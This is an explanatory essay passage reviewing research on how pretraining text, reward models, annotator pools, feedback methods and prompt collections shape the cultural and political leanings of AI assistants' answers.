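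With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens. A formatting mark scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with fewer than 405 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

This is good evidence that the reward models inherited the difference, but weaker evidence that the difference came from the pretraining text. The team checked pretrained versions of only the two small models, and the 21 comparisons used instruction-tuned models. Meta doesn't publish Llama's training data, so outsiders can't trace "Freedom" to any set of pages. The model families also differ in ways other than their training text.

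#### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using identical settings and data. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma version raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama version raised its scores for words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

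The amount of preference data mattered more than its source. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the team needed roughly 100,000 to narrow the gap. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's, and their gap with Llama's did not narrow during training on the 77,000 pairs and persisted at the largest amount of data. Some reward models from another team still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

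The starting model appears in the formula for the tuned model both directly and through the reward, so its leanings can count twice. If a reward model learned nothing from its annotators and scored each answer by the logarithm of the probability the starting model gave it, the tuned probabilities would be proportional to the starting ones raised to the power 1 + β. With β at 3, a starting model that advised the eldest child to take the job 60 per cent of the time would do so 84 per cent of the time after tuning, even if no annotator had preferred that advice. Real preference data move the reward away from this extreme, but the experiments suggest that they do so slowly.

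The choice between career and family is close to the contrast between agency and communion, but the reward models in this study scored one-word answers to an odd question, not advice. The study cites earlier work in which longer high-scoring answers showed the same qualitative patterns, which gives slight support for extending the results to advice. Whether an assistant tuned with a Llama-based reward model would advise more eldest children to move abroad remains untested.

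### State-written text and answers in Chinese

Unlike Christian and colleagues, Waight and colleagues could identify the text they were interested in. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for web pages in CulturaX that shared many five-word sequences with any of these articles. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents did, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent.

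Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text. The copying also weakens the idea that a model's implicit prior reflects how often each kind of writer appears, because a script reprinted by thousands of websites appears in training as thousands of pages expressing the same view. CulturaX's creators removed duplicates, but pages that reuse passages inside other material remain.

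Commercial models have probably trained on state-coordinated articles too. Waight and colleagues gave five of them the first ten words of distinctive phrases from these articles, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases. That rate was at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web.

To test whether the text changes answers, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and a third received a random sample of other Chinese web pages. All three then went through the same standard tuning in English. When the researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese, the version trained on scripted news gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent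 of the time, after only 6,400 documents. The other two versions also became more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy.

This is the clearest causal evidence on pretraining text considered so far, because the researchers changed only the text. The effect also survived tuning. Its size is harder to generalise to commercial models, which do not see this material concentrated at the end of pretraining. Ordinary web pages had a smaller effect, which means that some of the favourable tone comes from Chinese-language text in general.

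In commercial models, the team could vary only the language of the question. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and in English and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to the government, without knowing which prompt had produced it. The research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. The team found the same pattern when a language model judged answers to questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the party.

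The researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where it was freest, there was little difference, or the local answers were slightly more critical. People might write more warmly about their country in their own language, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap would then appear everywhere. The comparison is only a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways.

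The *Nature* audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the study's authors, reran the main ones on current models and reported that the core findings held. Newer models completed the state-coordinated phrases at much higher rates than older ones, and across 38 countries the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both languages.

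Answers about governments are relevant to assumed preferences when an assistant treats the language of a question as a clue to the asker's outlook, or falls back on what text in that language usually says. Yet in the audit of advice in ten countries, using the local language had no consistent effect. The conditions Waight and colleagues describe may explain why. They expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution produces a large volume of consistently worded text in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. Governments script news about leaders but rarely advice to eldest children, so text giving such advice has no single message for a model to learn.

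Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has probably been unintentional. That may change, since China has launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data, according to *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026).

### A model without modern text

A more drastic way to learn what modern text contributes is to train a model without it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. The training text consists of 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026). That is less than a twentieth of the text used to train Olmo 3.

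*The Economist* put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 leading models in 2026 and placed them on the same kind of cultural map that Tao and colleagues had used. Nearly all landed in the secular and socially liberal part of the map, some of them beyond Sweden, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. The one notable exception was Talkie, which gave much more conservative answers, though they were still less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries. According to the magazine's article, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), Talkie's answers rated God as extremely important and described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". They also supported law and order more strongly than those of any leading model.

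The date of the text may not explain the whole difference, because Talkie's tuning was also unusual. Its model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, lists etiquette manuals, encyclopaedias, letter-writing guides and poetry collections as the source of its instruction examples. Its developers then used preference optimisation, with another language model judging Talkie's answers. The old reference works would push Talkie further from modern values, while a modern judge might pull it back, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

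Why Evolution Is True reads the magazine's chart as placing Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, lower than nearly all countries on the axis from traditional to secular values but high on the axis of personal freedom. If that reading is right, a model doesn't need pre-1931 text to give traditional answers on religion.

Talkie shows that a model's answers to values questions can change a lot when its developers change both the text and the tuning. Its answers don't represent the views of people in 1930, most of whom published nothing. Talkie also differs from the Chinese experiment, in which the researchers changed only the text.

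### Why do Chinese models answer like Americans?

If text matters this much, models from Chinese companies, which presumably see more Chinese writing, might answer more like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues tested ten Chinese and ten American models on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about themes such as care, loyalty and authority, and on 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They adjusted for people's and models' general tendency to give high or low ratings, then measured how closely each model's pattern of ratings matched each participant's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

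All 20 models answered more like American than Chinese participants on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to American participants was on average 0.30 higher than to Chinese participants, and the gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking the questions in the participants' language raised a model's similarity to them by about 0.04, and so did assigning the model their nationality. Five models refused some of the survey questions, so that part of the comparison used the other 15.

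The moral questionnaire itself seems to favour Americans somewhat, since even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models leaned towards Americans by much more than that, so this bias doesn't explain the whole gap. About a third of the gap came from the questions on care, which the models and the Americans rated highest and the Chinese participants rated only about average.

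Chinese models differ from American ones on politics. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that a model's region of origin affects how it rates political figures, through its training data, its languages and local rules on content. Regulation is a separate cause from the training text. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Jurnalul reports that Chinese models avoid or limit answers about Taiwanese independence and the Tiananmen Square events, yet many give progressive answers on same-sex marriage and gun control. Regulation can account for the restricted answers, but the progressive ones need another explanation.

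Haslett and colleagues speculate about three possible explanations. Chinese developers may rely on the same English-heavy web text as American ones. They may have trained their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Or they may use tuning methods that American companies designed, with similar ideas of what counts as harmful.

There is some suggestive evidence for distillation. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek used its models' outputs, and reporters have found a DeepSeek model identifying itself as GPT-4. Tunguz (2026), an investor who wrote about the results of *The Economist*'s test, points out that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 landed very close together. But DeepSeek's later V4 Flash was far from R1, and with 25 models on a map with only two axes, some pairs will be close by chance. Distillation also can't explain where the American models got their values,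 so at most it passes on a lean that began elsewhere.

Shared text can explain such a beginning, and the experiment with scripted news shows that text can change a model's answers even after tuning. But shared text does not obviously explain the liberal part of the lean, which appeared in OpenAI's tuned models and not in the base models in Santurkar and colleagues' test. Web text that is half English would make a model sound American, but not necessarily liberal.

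Tuning is a plausible explanation for the care result, since developers commonly train assistants to avoid harm and the care questions are largely about harm. But this is only an argument, because Haslett and colleagues tested finished models, not the base models they were built from. If Chinese base models already answered like liberal Americans, the cause would have to lie in the pretraining text, including any outputs from American models in it. If the lean appeared only after tuning, it would have to come from the example answers or from the people or models that judged them.

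## Who gives the feedback, and whose preferences does it record?

If tuning adds a lean that the pretraining text lacks, it may come from the people who wrote and compared the example answers. Several developers described these annotators in papers from the early 2020s, which show that they often applied someone else's standards. Their choices are therefore an uncertain record of their own preferences.

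### The first annotators

OpenAI hired the 40 or so contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies workers to label data. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers, so they gave applicants a screening test. Part of the test measured how often an applicant's rankings and warnings about sensitive text matched the researchers' own. The team used 75 per cent agreement as a soft cut-off, according to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis of what annotators are for. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for tuning with a reward model built from human judgements.)

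Some of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that 53 per cent of respondents were Southeast Asian and 17 per cent were American. Three quarters were under 35, and 90 per cent had an undergraduate or master's degree. The survey had so few respondents that each one accounts for at least 2.5 percentage points.

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group from the same two companies, who did not take the screening test or produce training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 per cent. Screening for agreement with the researchers therefore doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform group.

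Agreement rates near 73 per cent are common in this kind of work, but they are hard to interpret. Two annotators choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. A rate of 73 per cent would arise if every annotator picked the more popular answer 84 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). It would also arise if all annotators agreed on 46 per cent of the comparisons and chose at random on the rest (0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73). If the second explanation is closer to the truth, more than half of the comparisons contain no information about what people want.

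*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's first large set of feedback, which relied on about 30 regular workers. Half came from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. According to Chalkidis, all lived in the United States, 68 per cent were White, about 80 per cent were 45 or younger and more than 70 per cent had a degree. The team chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not remove them for disagreeing with the researchers or with one another.

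Although the two halves were similar in size, the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85 per cent of the comparisons in a typical week. They tended to take on more work and, being paid per task, had a reason to work quickly. The work was unevenly divided in other projects too. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 Americans to provoke harmful answers, and about 50 of them made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data.

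In a table of annotators' demographics, each person counts once, however many comparisons they made. A reward model learns from the comparisons, so even if the annotators matched the census exactly, its training data could mostly record the judgements of a few prolific workers.

These pools differed in nationality but had similar levels of education. Two thirds of Anthropic's red team had a degree, compared with about a third of Americans in the census, and WebGPT's contractors usually had one because the work was difficult. This is consistent with the earlier observation that OpenAI's tuned models resemble educated people. The raters for Google's *LaMDA* (2022), an early chatbot, included a larger share of people aged 25 to 34 than its user base did.

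### What developers disclose now

Such detail has become rare. Chalkidis read the papers, technical reports and system cards (safety documents that accompany a release) for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. He graded the documents on ten questions about the models' objectives and feedback. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave detailed answers, and only for their early models.

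Chalkidis found nothing further in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models about how the company hires or trains annotators. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside companies hire and manage the workers, and list tasks such as choosing between answers and looking for safety problems. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not report how many people made them or what their backgrounds were. Google mentioned considering gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects. Chalkidis found no information about hiring for Google's open Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen.

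Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, also write that developers have virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds since 2022, but they rely on Chalkidis for this, so it is not independent confirmation. A survey of documents also can't show practices that companies don't report. Chalkidis cites journalists who have reported since 2023 that AI companies outsource much of the annotation, mainly to poorer countries. If that is right, the surveys from 2022 are a poor guide to who gives feedback today.

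*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which examines whose culture the method reflects, is more optimistic. It argues that the pool of people giving feedback became much more diverse once ChatGPT's users, in 193 countries, could rate its answers. But the paper doesn't show who uses the rating buttons or how much their ratings affect training. Users who choose to rate answers may also differ from those who don't.

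Chalkidis suggests that companies may have little new to report about human feedback and now use their documents mainly to describe new capabilities. He also points to the growing use of feedback from models. Olmo 3's documentation is unusually full, but it contains little about human annotators because software chose the preferred answers for the chat version.

### Whose standards do annotators apply?

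Knowing who the annotators were is not enough to tell whose preferences they recorded, because annotators also follow instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. A person who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders without changing their own view of either. For Llama 2's training, Meta told the people writing example answers to put harmlessness first when a prompt might lead to a problematic response.

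In a passage that Coyne quotes, the InstructGPT researchers acknowledged, "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the guidelines and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

Coyne calls this role extension, because the annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Developers who want annotators to do this should hire people who agree with them, test applicants against the designers' own answers and remove those who diverge. They have no reason to want a representative pool. On Coyne's account, we should expect the annotator pool to resemble the designers, and complaints about its lack of diversity are misplaced.

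Annotators can also supply evidence about something the designers don't know, and whom to hire then depends on what the evidence is about. To judge whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a drug, developers need people who know about medicine, and a majority verdict may be good enough. To learn whether a community would find a song lyric offensive, they need a representative sample of its members, or people who know the community well. They should also keep the percentages on each side, because the division of opinion is part of the answer.

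The remaining role Coyne describes for annotators is authority, in which developers have a reason to follow the annotators' decision because of who made it, even if they think it mistaken, much as a court accepts a jury's verdict. An individual freelancer has no such standing. Coyne argues that a randomly chosen, representative group might acquire it and act as a "mini-legislature", provided the developer consents. He recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether an assistant should say who won a disputed election or refuse to answer. Removing members for disagreeing with the researchers would undermine the group's authority.

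Real projects mix these roles. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classifies as evidence, but it also discussed difficult cases with them on Slack. OpenAI told its annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whether to judge by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Some may have tried to guess what OpenAI wanted while others followed their own taste, and the resulting data don't show who did which. Coyne infers these roles from the papers, and nobody in these projects appears to have asked the annotators what they thought they were doing. He recommends interviewing annotators next.

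None of the three roles fully suits the eldest child's question. No expert knows the right answer, a designer's opinion about someone else's parents deserves no special weight, and a representative assembly could not decide for the writer. Annotators could at least provide evidence of how people in such families differ, but only if developers hired people who had faced the same choice and recorded how their answers split.

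### When a model judges the answers

Constitutional AI replaces many of the human judgements with a model's. People write a list of principles, a language model decides which answer fits them better, and those decisions serve as preference data. This is one form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It costs much less than human annotation, and Coyne cites early studies in which it did about as well as human feedback, or better, on benchmarks.

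The designers' assumptions enter through the list of principles. Coyne argues that written principles can express more of the designers' preferences than a bare instruction to avoid harm. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's list included statements that echo the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others that encourage attention to non-Western perspectives. Outsiders can read such a list and object to it, but they can't inspect the private standards of 40 contractors.

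The judging model still has to interpret the principles. Suppose one principle favours the answer that shows more respect for the user's family. For the eldest child, respect could mean believing the parents when they say they will manage, or taking the relatives' objections seriously. Coyne attributes the model's interpretation to what it learned in pretraining. What it learned may reflect community standards, moral reasoning independent of them, or a mixture, and developers can't easily tell which.

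When a model judges the answers, its own training also influences which ones it prefers. GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answer in many of Olmo 3's pairs, so an open model from a non-profit institute may have absorbed assumptions from OpenAI's undisclosed annotators. When 40 people judge answers, some of their individual quirks cancel out, but if one model judges every pair, its preferences affect all the data in the same direction.

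A group outside the company can write the principles instead. Chalkidis reports that about 1,000 American adults contributed to a list in a project involving Anthropic, and that a model tuned on that list was less socially biased on many measures than one tuned on Anthropic's own. This changes whose wishes the principles reflect, but a model still interprets the principles.

### Judgements that are not preferences

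Human judgements are a useful check on all this only if the people making them have preferences about the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotators don't. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in the 1960s that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later showed that people also construct preferences on the spot, from whatever the wording of a question brings to mind.

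The researchers looked for the same behaviour in two collections of ratings. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical chatbot exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They judged that 25 of these cases involved no real preference. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have made up their preferences on the spot. For example, someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the next. Because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, they don't show what share of all ratings reflects no real preference.

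The other collection, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and in 16.7 per cent of comparisons a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. The researchers acknowledge that one of them decided which prompts were equivalent, and that they had few pairs.

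Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and gave each annotator an inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of the person's ratings within a theme divided by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. They report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

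Both figures probably overstate the effect. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, and dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the labels, an appendix gives counts from simulated panels of five people instead of the 18.6 per cent. In these simulations, 17 labels changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The appendix gives no count for a randomly chosen half. Small panels will sometimes reverse a close verdict by chance, so inconsistency may explain only part of the change.

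The inconsistency ratio may also count careful judgement as inconsistency, because prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Someone who gives a low rating to a question about recognising child abuse and a high rating to a request for help in committing it will have varied ratings within the theme, while someone who condemns every prompt on the subject will appear consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators gave harsher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model.

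These objections do not affect the three scores for the same greeting. Some of the data that developers use to train reward models records no preference, but how much is unknown.

Repeating questions cannot detect every problem. One annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When they compare replies to the eldest child, the first might choose a plan for arranging paid care and the second a reply that acknowledges the writer's guilt. Both could make the same choice every time, even if they agree completely about what children owe their parents.

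### How much do demographics explain?

Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and others of two preference datasets. Annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. The rest came from differences between people or from ambiguous tasks, but this does not show that the disagreements followed age, sex or nationality.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found little difference between raters of different nationalities, genders and ages. They had 550 people judge more than 2,200 everyday dilemmas, with ten people for each. In each dilemma, one action displayed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and the other did not. English and American raters both chose the assertive action 49 per cent of the time and the empathetic action 42 per cent of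 the time. Men and women also both chose the assertive action 49 per cent of the time. The largest age gap on empathy was between people under 35, who chose the empathetic action 47 per cent of the time, and those aged 45 to 54, who chose it 41 per cent of the time.

These averages could hide much larger disagreements. Suppose younger raters all favoured confronting a colleague in one dilemma and keeping quiet in another, and older raters favoured the reverse. Both groups would choose the assertive action half the time, despite disagreeing on both dilemmas. The design also pushed the averages towards the middle, because the researchers had a model write some dilemmas in which the trait seemed the better choice, some in which it seemed the worse one and some in which neither action was clearly better. English or American raters gave 93 per cent of the ratings, so the study cannot show much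 about cultural differences.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographics explained almost nothing, but they were predicting how inconsistent an annotator was, not which answers the person preferred. Age, education, income and politics had tiny effects, so developers couldn't avoid unstable ratings by recruiting from a particular group.

Studies of values and offensive language do find group differences. Coyne quotes work by Gordon and colleagues on detecting toxic comments, in which a classifier's measured performance fell once the researchers properly counted labels from people outside the majority. This means those people labelled some comments differently from the majority. Haslett and colleagues' American and Chinese participants also rated questions about care differently, as described earlier. Opinion polls have long found large differences between political and religious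 groups on particular issues.

Demographics can explain very little of the variation in individual judgements and still change which answer the majority gives. If one of two equal-sized groups tells the eldest child to stay 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, group membership explains only 4 per cent of the variance in annotators' answers. The variance of an evenly split yes-or-no answer is 0.25, and the difference between the groups contributes 0.1², or 0.01. But a developer who hired from only one group would record a clear majority for staying or for leaving, depending on which group it was.

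## How do the prompts and the answers on offer limit what feedback can teach?

Even if a developer recruited annotators who matched the world's adults in age, country, income and religion, their feedback would cover only the questions the developer showed them, and they could choose only among the answers on the screen.

### Whose questions enter the training data?

If few prompts concern family obligations, annotators rarely get to correct a model's advice about them, however varied their own families are. Many of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers before ChatGPT was released, so even a worldwide pool of annotators would have spent much of its time ranking answers to those customers' requests.

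Developers can also use public collections of conversations, which attract particular kinds of user. *WildChat* (2024) gathered a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a larger release of the same collection, the offer ran on Hugging Face Spaces, where people host applications built on AI models. Daily traffic has huge spikes late in that release, and the paper uses only conversations from before September 2024 to exclude activity that was not really conversation. A developer who trained on the whole release would treat that activity as a sample of what people ask.

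*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations that 210,000 users had with 25 models, through a demonstration of the Vicuna model and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers. They cover more than 150 languages, but about 78 per cent are in English, according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026). That paper describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models and tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts first.

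WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ in their topics. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, shows a cluster of requests for Midjourney prompts (instructions for an image generator) in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Olmo 3 Instruct's training prompts include some from WildChat, so part of its tuning reflects the requests of people who knew where to find free access to GPT models. The comparison of WildChat and Alpaca showed that the choice of collection can also affect a model's stances, although those two sets differ in their answers as well as their prompts.

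### Who uses assistants now?

Ordinary use differs from these collections. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had language models classify about a million messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of use. Only 4.2 per cent of messages concerned programming, whereas mathematics and coding exercises make up a large part of Olmo 3 Instruct's prompts.

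The mix of users has changed too. Soon after the launch, about 80 per cent of active users had typically masculine first names, but by June 2025 only 48 per cent did. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, so these figures may describe the prompts available for training better than they describe all users.

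A prompt mix copied from this traffic would be much broader than InstructGPT's, but it would contain few questions like the eldest child's. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9 per cent of messages. At that rate, about 630 of the roughly 33,000 prompts that InstructGPT's contractors ranked would have been on those subjects, and only some of those would have concerned duties to parents. People under 26 are also less likely than older people to have parents who need regular help.

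People in different countries ask ChatGPT about different things, which global averages don't show. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its main title with another study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. These contain 202,590 conversations, dating from December 2022 to as late as February 2026. Personal use made up 55 to 64 per cent of conversations in each country. Health accounted for 17.3 per cent of conversations in Brazil and 10.1 per cent in India. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2 per cent, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria, at 7.0 per cent. Religion was a distinct theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

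OpenAI's own classification largely obscures these topics because it can put questions about symptoms and religious practice in the same category, practical guidance. A developer could therefore match the worldwide share of practical guidance exactly without including any religious questions.

Filtering prompts by language can remove a larger share of personal conversations than of task requests. By the end of the period, people were sharing feelings or reflections in about a fifth of conversations in each country. One of the researchers read 400 of these expressive conversations, and nearly all included a request that depended on what the person had disclosed. One user in India, for example, described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. In India, a developer who kept only English prompts would discard about 11 per cent of the conversations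 that asked the model to carry out a task and 31 per cent of the expressive ones. These shares are approximate, because language-detection software often mislabels Hindi written in Latin letters.

The participants do not represent their countries, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited them through a site for paid online tasks and two thirds were men. Their histories still show how a few people can dominate a sample of prompts. Participants averaged 162 conversations, but half had 60 or fewer and three quarters had 193 or fewer. The busiest quarter supplied at least 58 per cent of the total. Prolific annotators can dominate preference data in the same way. A developer can limit this by capping each person's contribution, as Chatterji and colleagues did in one of their samples by taking at most six messages per user.

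### What can a choice between two answers reveal?

Even if the prompts include the eldest child's question, the available answers may not include the one an annotator wants. Suppose an annotator believes that a family should make such a decision together. She wants the assistant to suggest talking with the parents, siblings and relatives, and to look for ways to stay close to home. Both answers on her screen recommend taking the job and paying for care, and both treat the decision as the writer's alone. She picks answer A because it is warm and answer B is brusque.

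The record shows that she preferred A to B. A tally of the values in the chosen answers would include her as a supporter of individualist advice, and instruction tuning on those answers would teach the model to write more such advice.

A simple reward model shows exactly what is missing. Let F(y) measure how family-centred an answer y is and K(y) how kind it is, and let the reward be a weighted sum of the two. Most reward models treat the probability that a person chooses A over B as depending only on the difference between their rewards, which is

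$$r(A)-r(B)=w_F\,[F(A)-F(B)]+w_K\,[K(A)-K(B)]$$

The weights w_F and w_K represent how much the annotator cares about each quality. Since A and B are equally individualist, F(A) − F(B) is zero and w_F drops out. Her choice is evidence that she values kindness, but it would be just as likely whether she strongly favoured or disliked family-centred advice. Hiring a thousand more annotators would not help if they all saw the same pair. The reward model's pretraining would largely determine how it scores family-centred answers, so the inherited values that Christian and colleagues found would matter most there.

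Under the formula for the tuned model, an annotator's feedback can make the answer she wants rarer if that answer was never among the options. Suppose the starting model writes A 60 per cent of the time, B 39 per cent and the family-centred answer C 1 per cent, and the annotator would value them at 1, 0 and 3. If the reward model learned all three values, tuning with β at 3 would raise C to 87 per cent. If it scored C at 0, like B, because its training data held no evidence about such answers, tuning would raise A to 97 per cent and cut C to less than 0.1 per cent.

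Asking annotators to rate each answer would help a little. Low ratings for both answers would show that an annotator was dissatisfied, but not what she had wanted instead.

### Do models offer different answers?

This would seldom be a problem if models' answers varied as much as people's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, compared the variation in each. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and prepared four short answers to each. For 70 per cent of the prompts, the answers varied along one of the two axes of the cultural map that Tao and colleagues used, from traditional to secular values or from survival to self-expression values. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of the axis, one was balanced, and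 the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to match each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person chose their favourite answer to 20 of the prompts, usually in their country's main language. The team gave a choice 1 point if it was secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented, and averaged each person's points on each axis.

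Most people's averages were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell into each quarter of the map. The five countries' results were similar, so most of the disagreement was within countries. The researchers suggest the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political, unlike survey questions about God or abortion. A developer who gave each country its own default would have missed most of the variation in this test.

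The team then put the same prompts to 21 models current in early 2025, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge each reply against the balanced answer. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter. Replies in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but were less tightly clustered. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

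Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English replies matched only 41 per cent of human preferences. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two axes. The other 59 per cent would not necessarily have rejected the models' answers. People often chose the default Llama answer: 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice among four.

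The main analysis leaves out the default choices because the default usually gave people two secular or two self-expressive options and only one of the opposite kind. This is a fair reason, but leaving them out removes many cases where people liked what models normally write. When the default choices were included, people's preferences moved towards self-expression, although many in every country still favoured survival-oriented answers and the other axis stayed balanced.

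Leaving out the default choices also makes each person's score noisy. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two axes, and an American who chose the default at the average rate would have had only five or six choices left to determine their position on both. Someone choosing at random could easily score far from the centre, so some of the apparent variety among people is probably chance. The similarity among the models is better established, because each model's position is an average over many more replies.

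### Making the candidate answers differ

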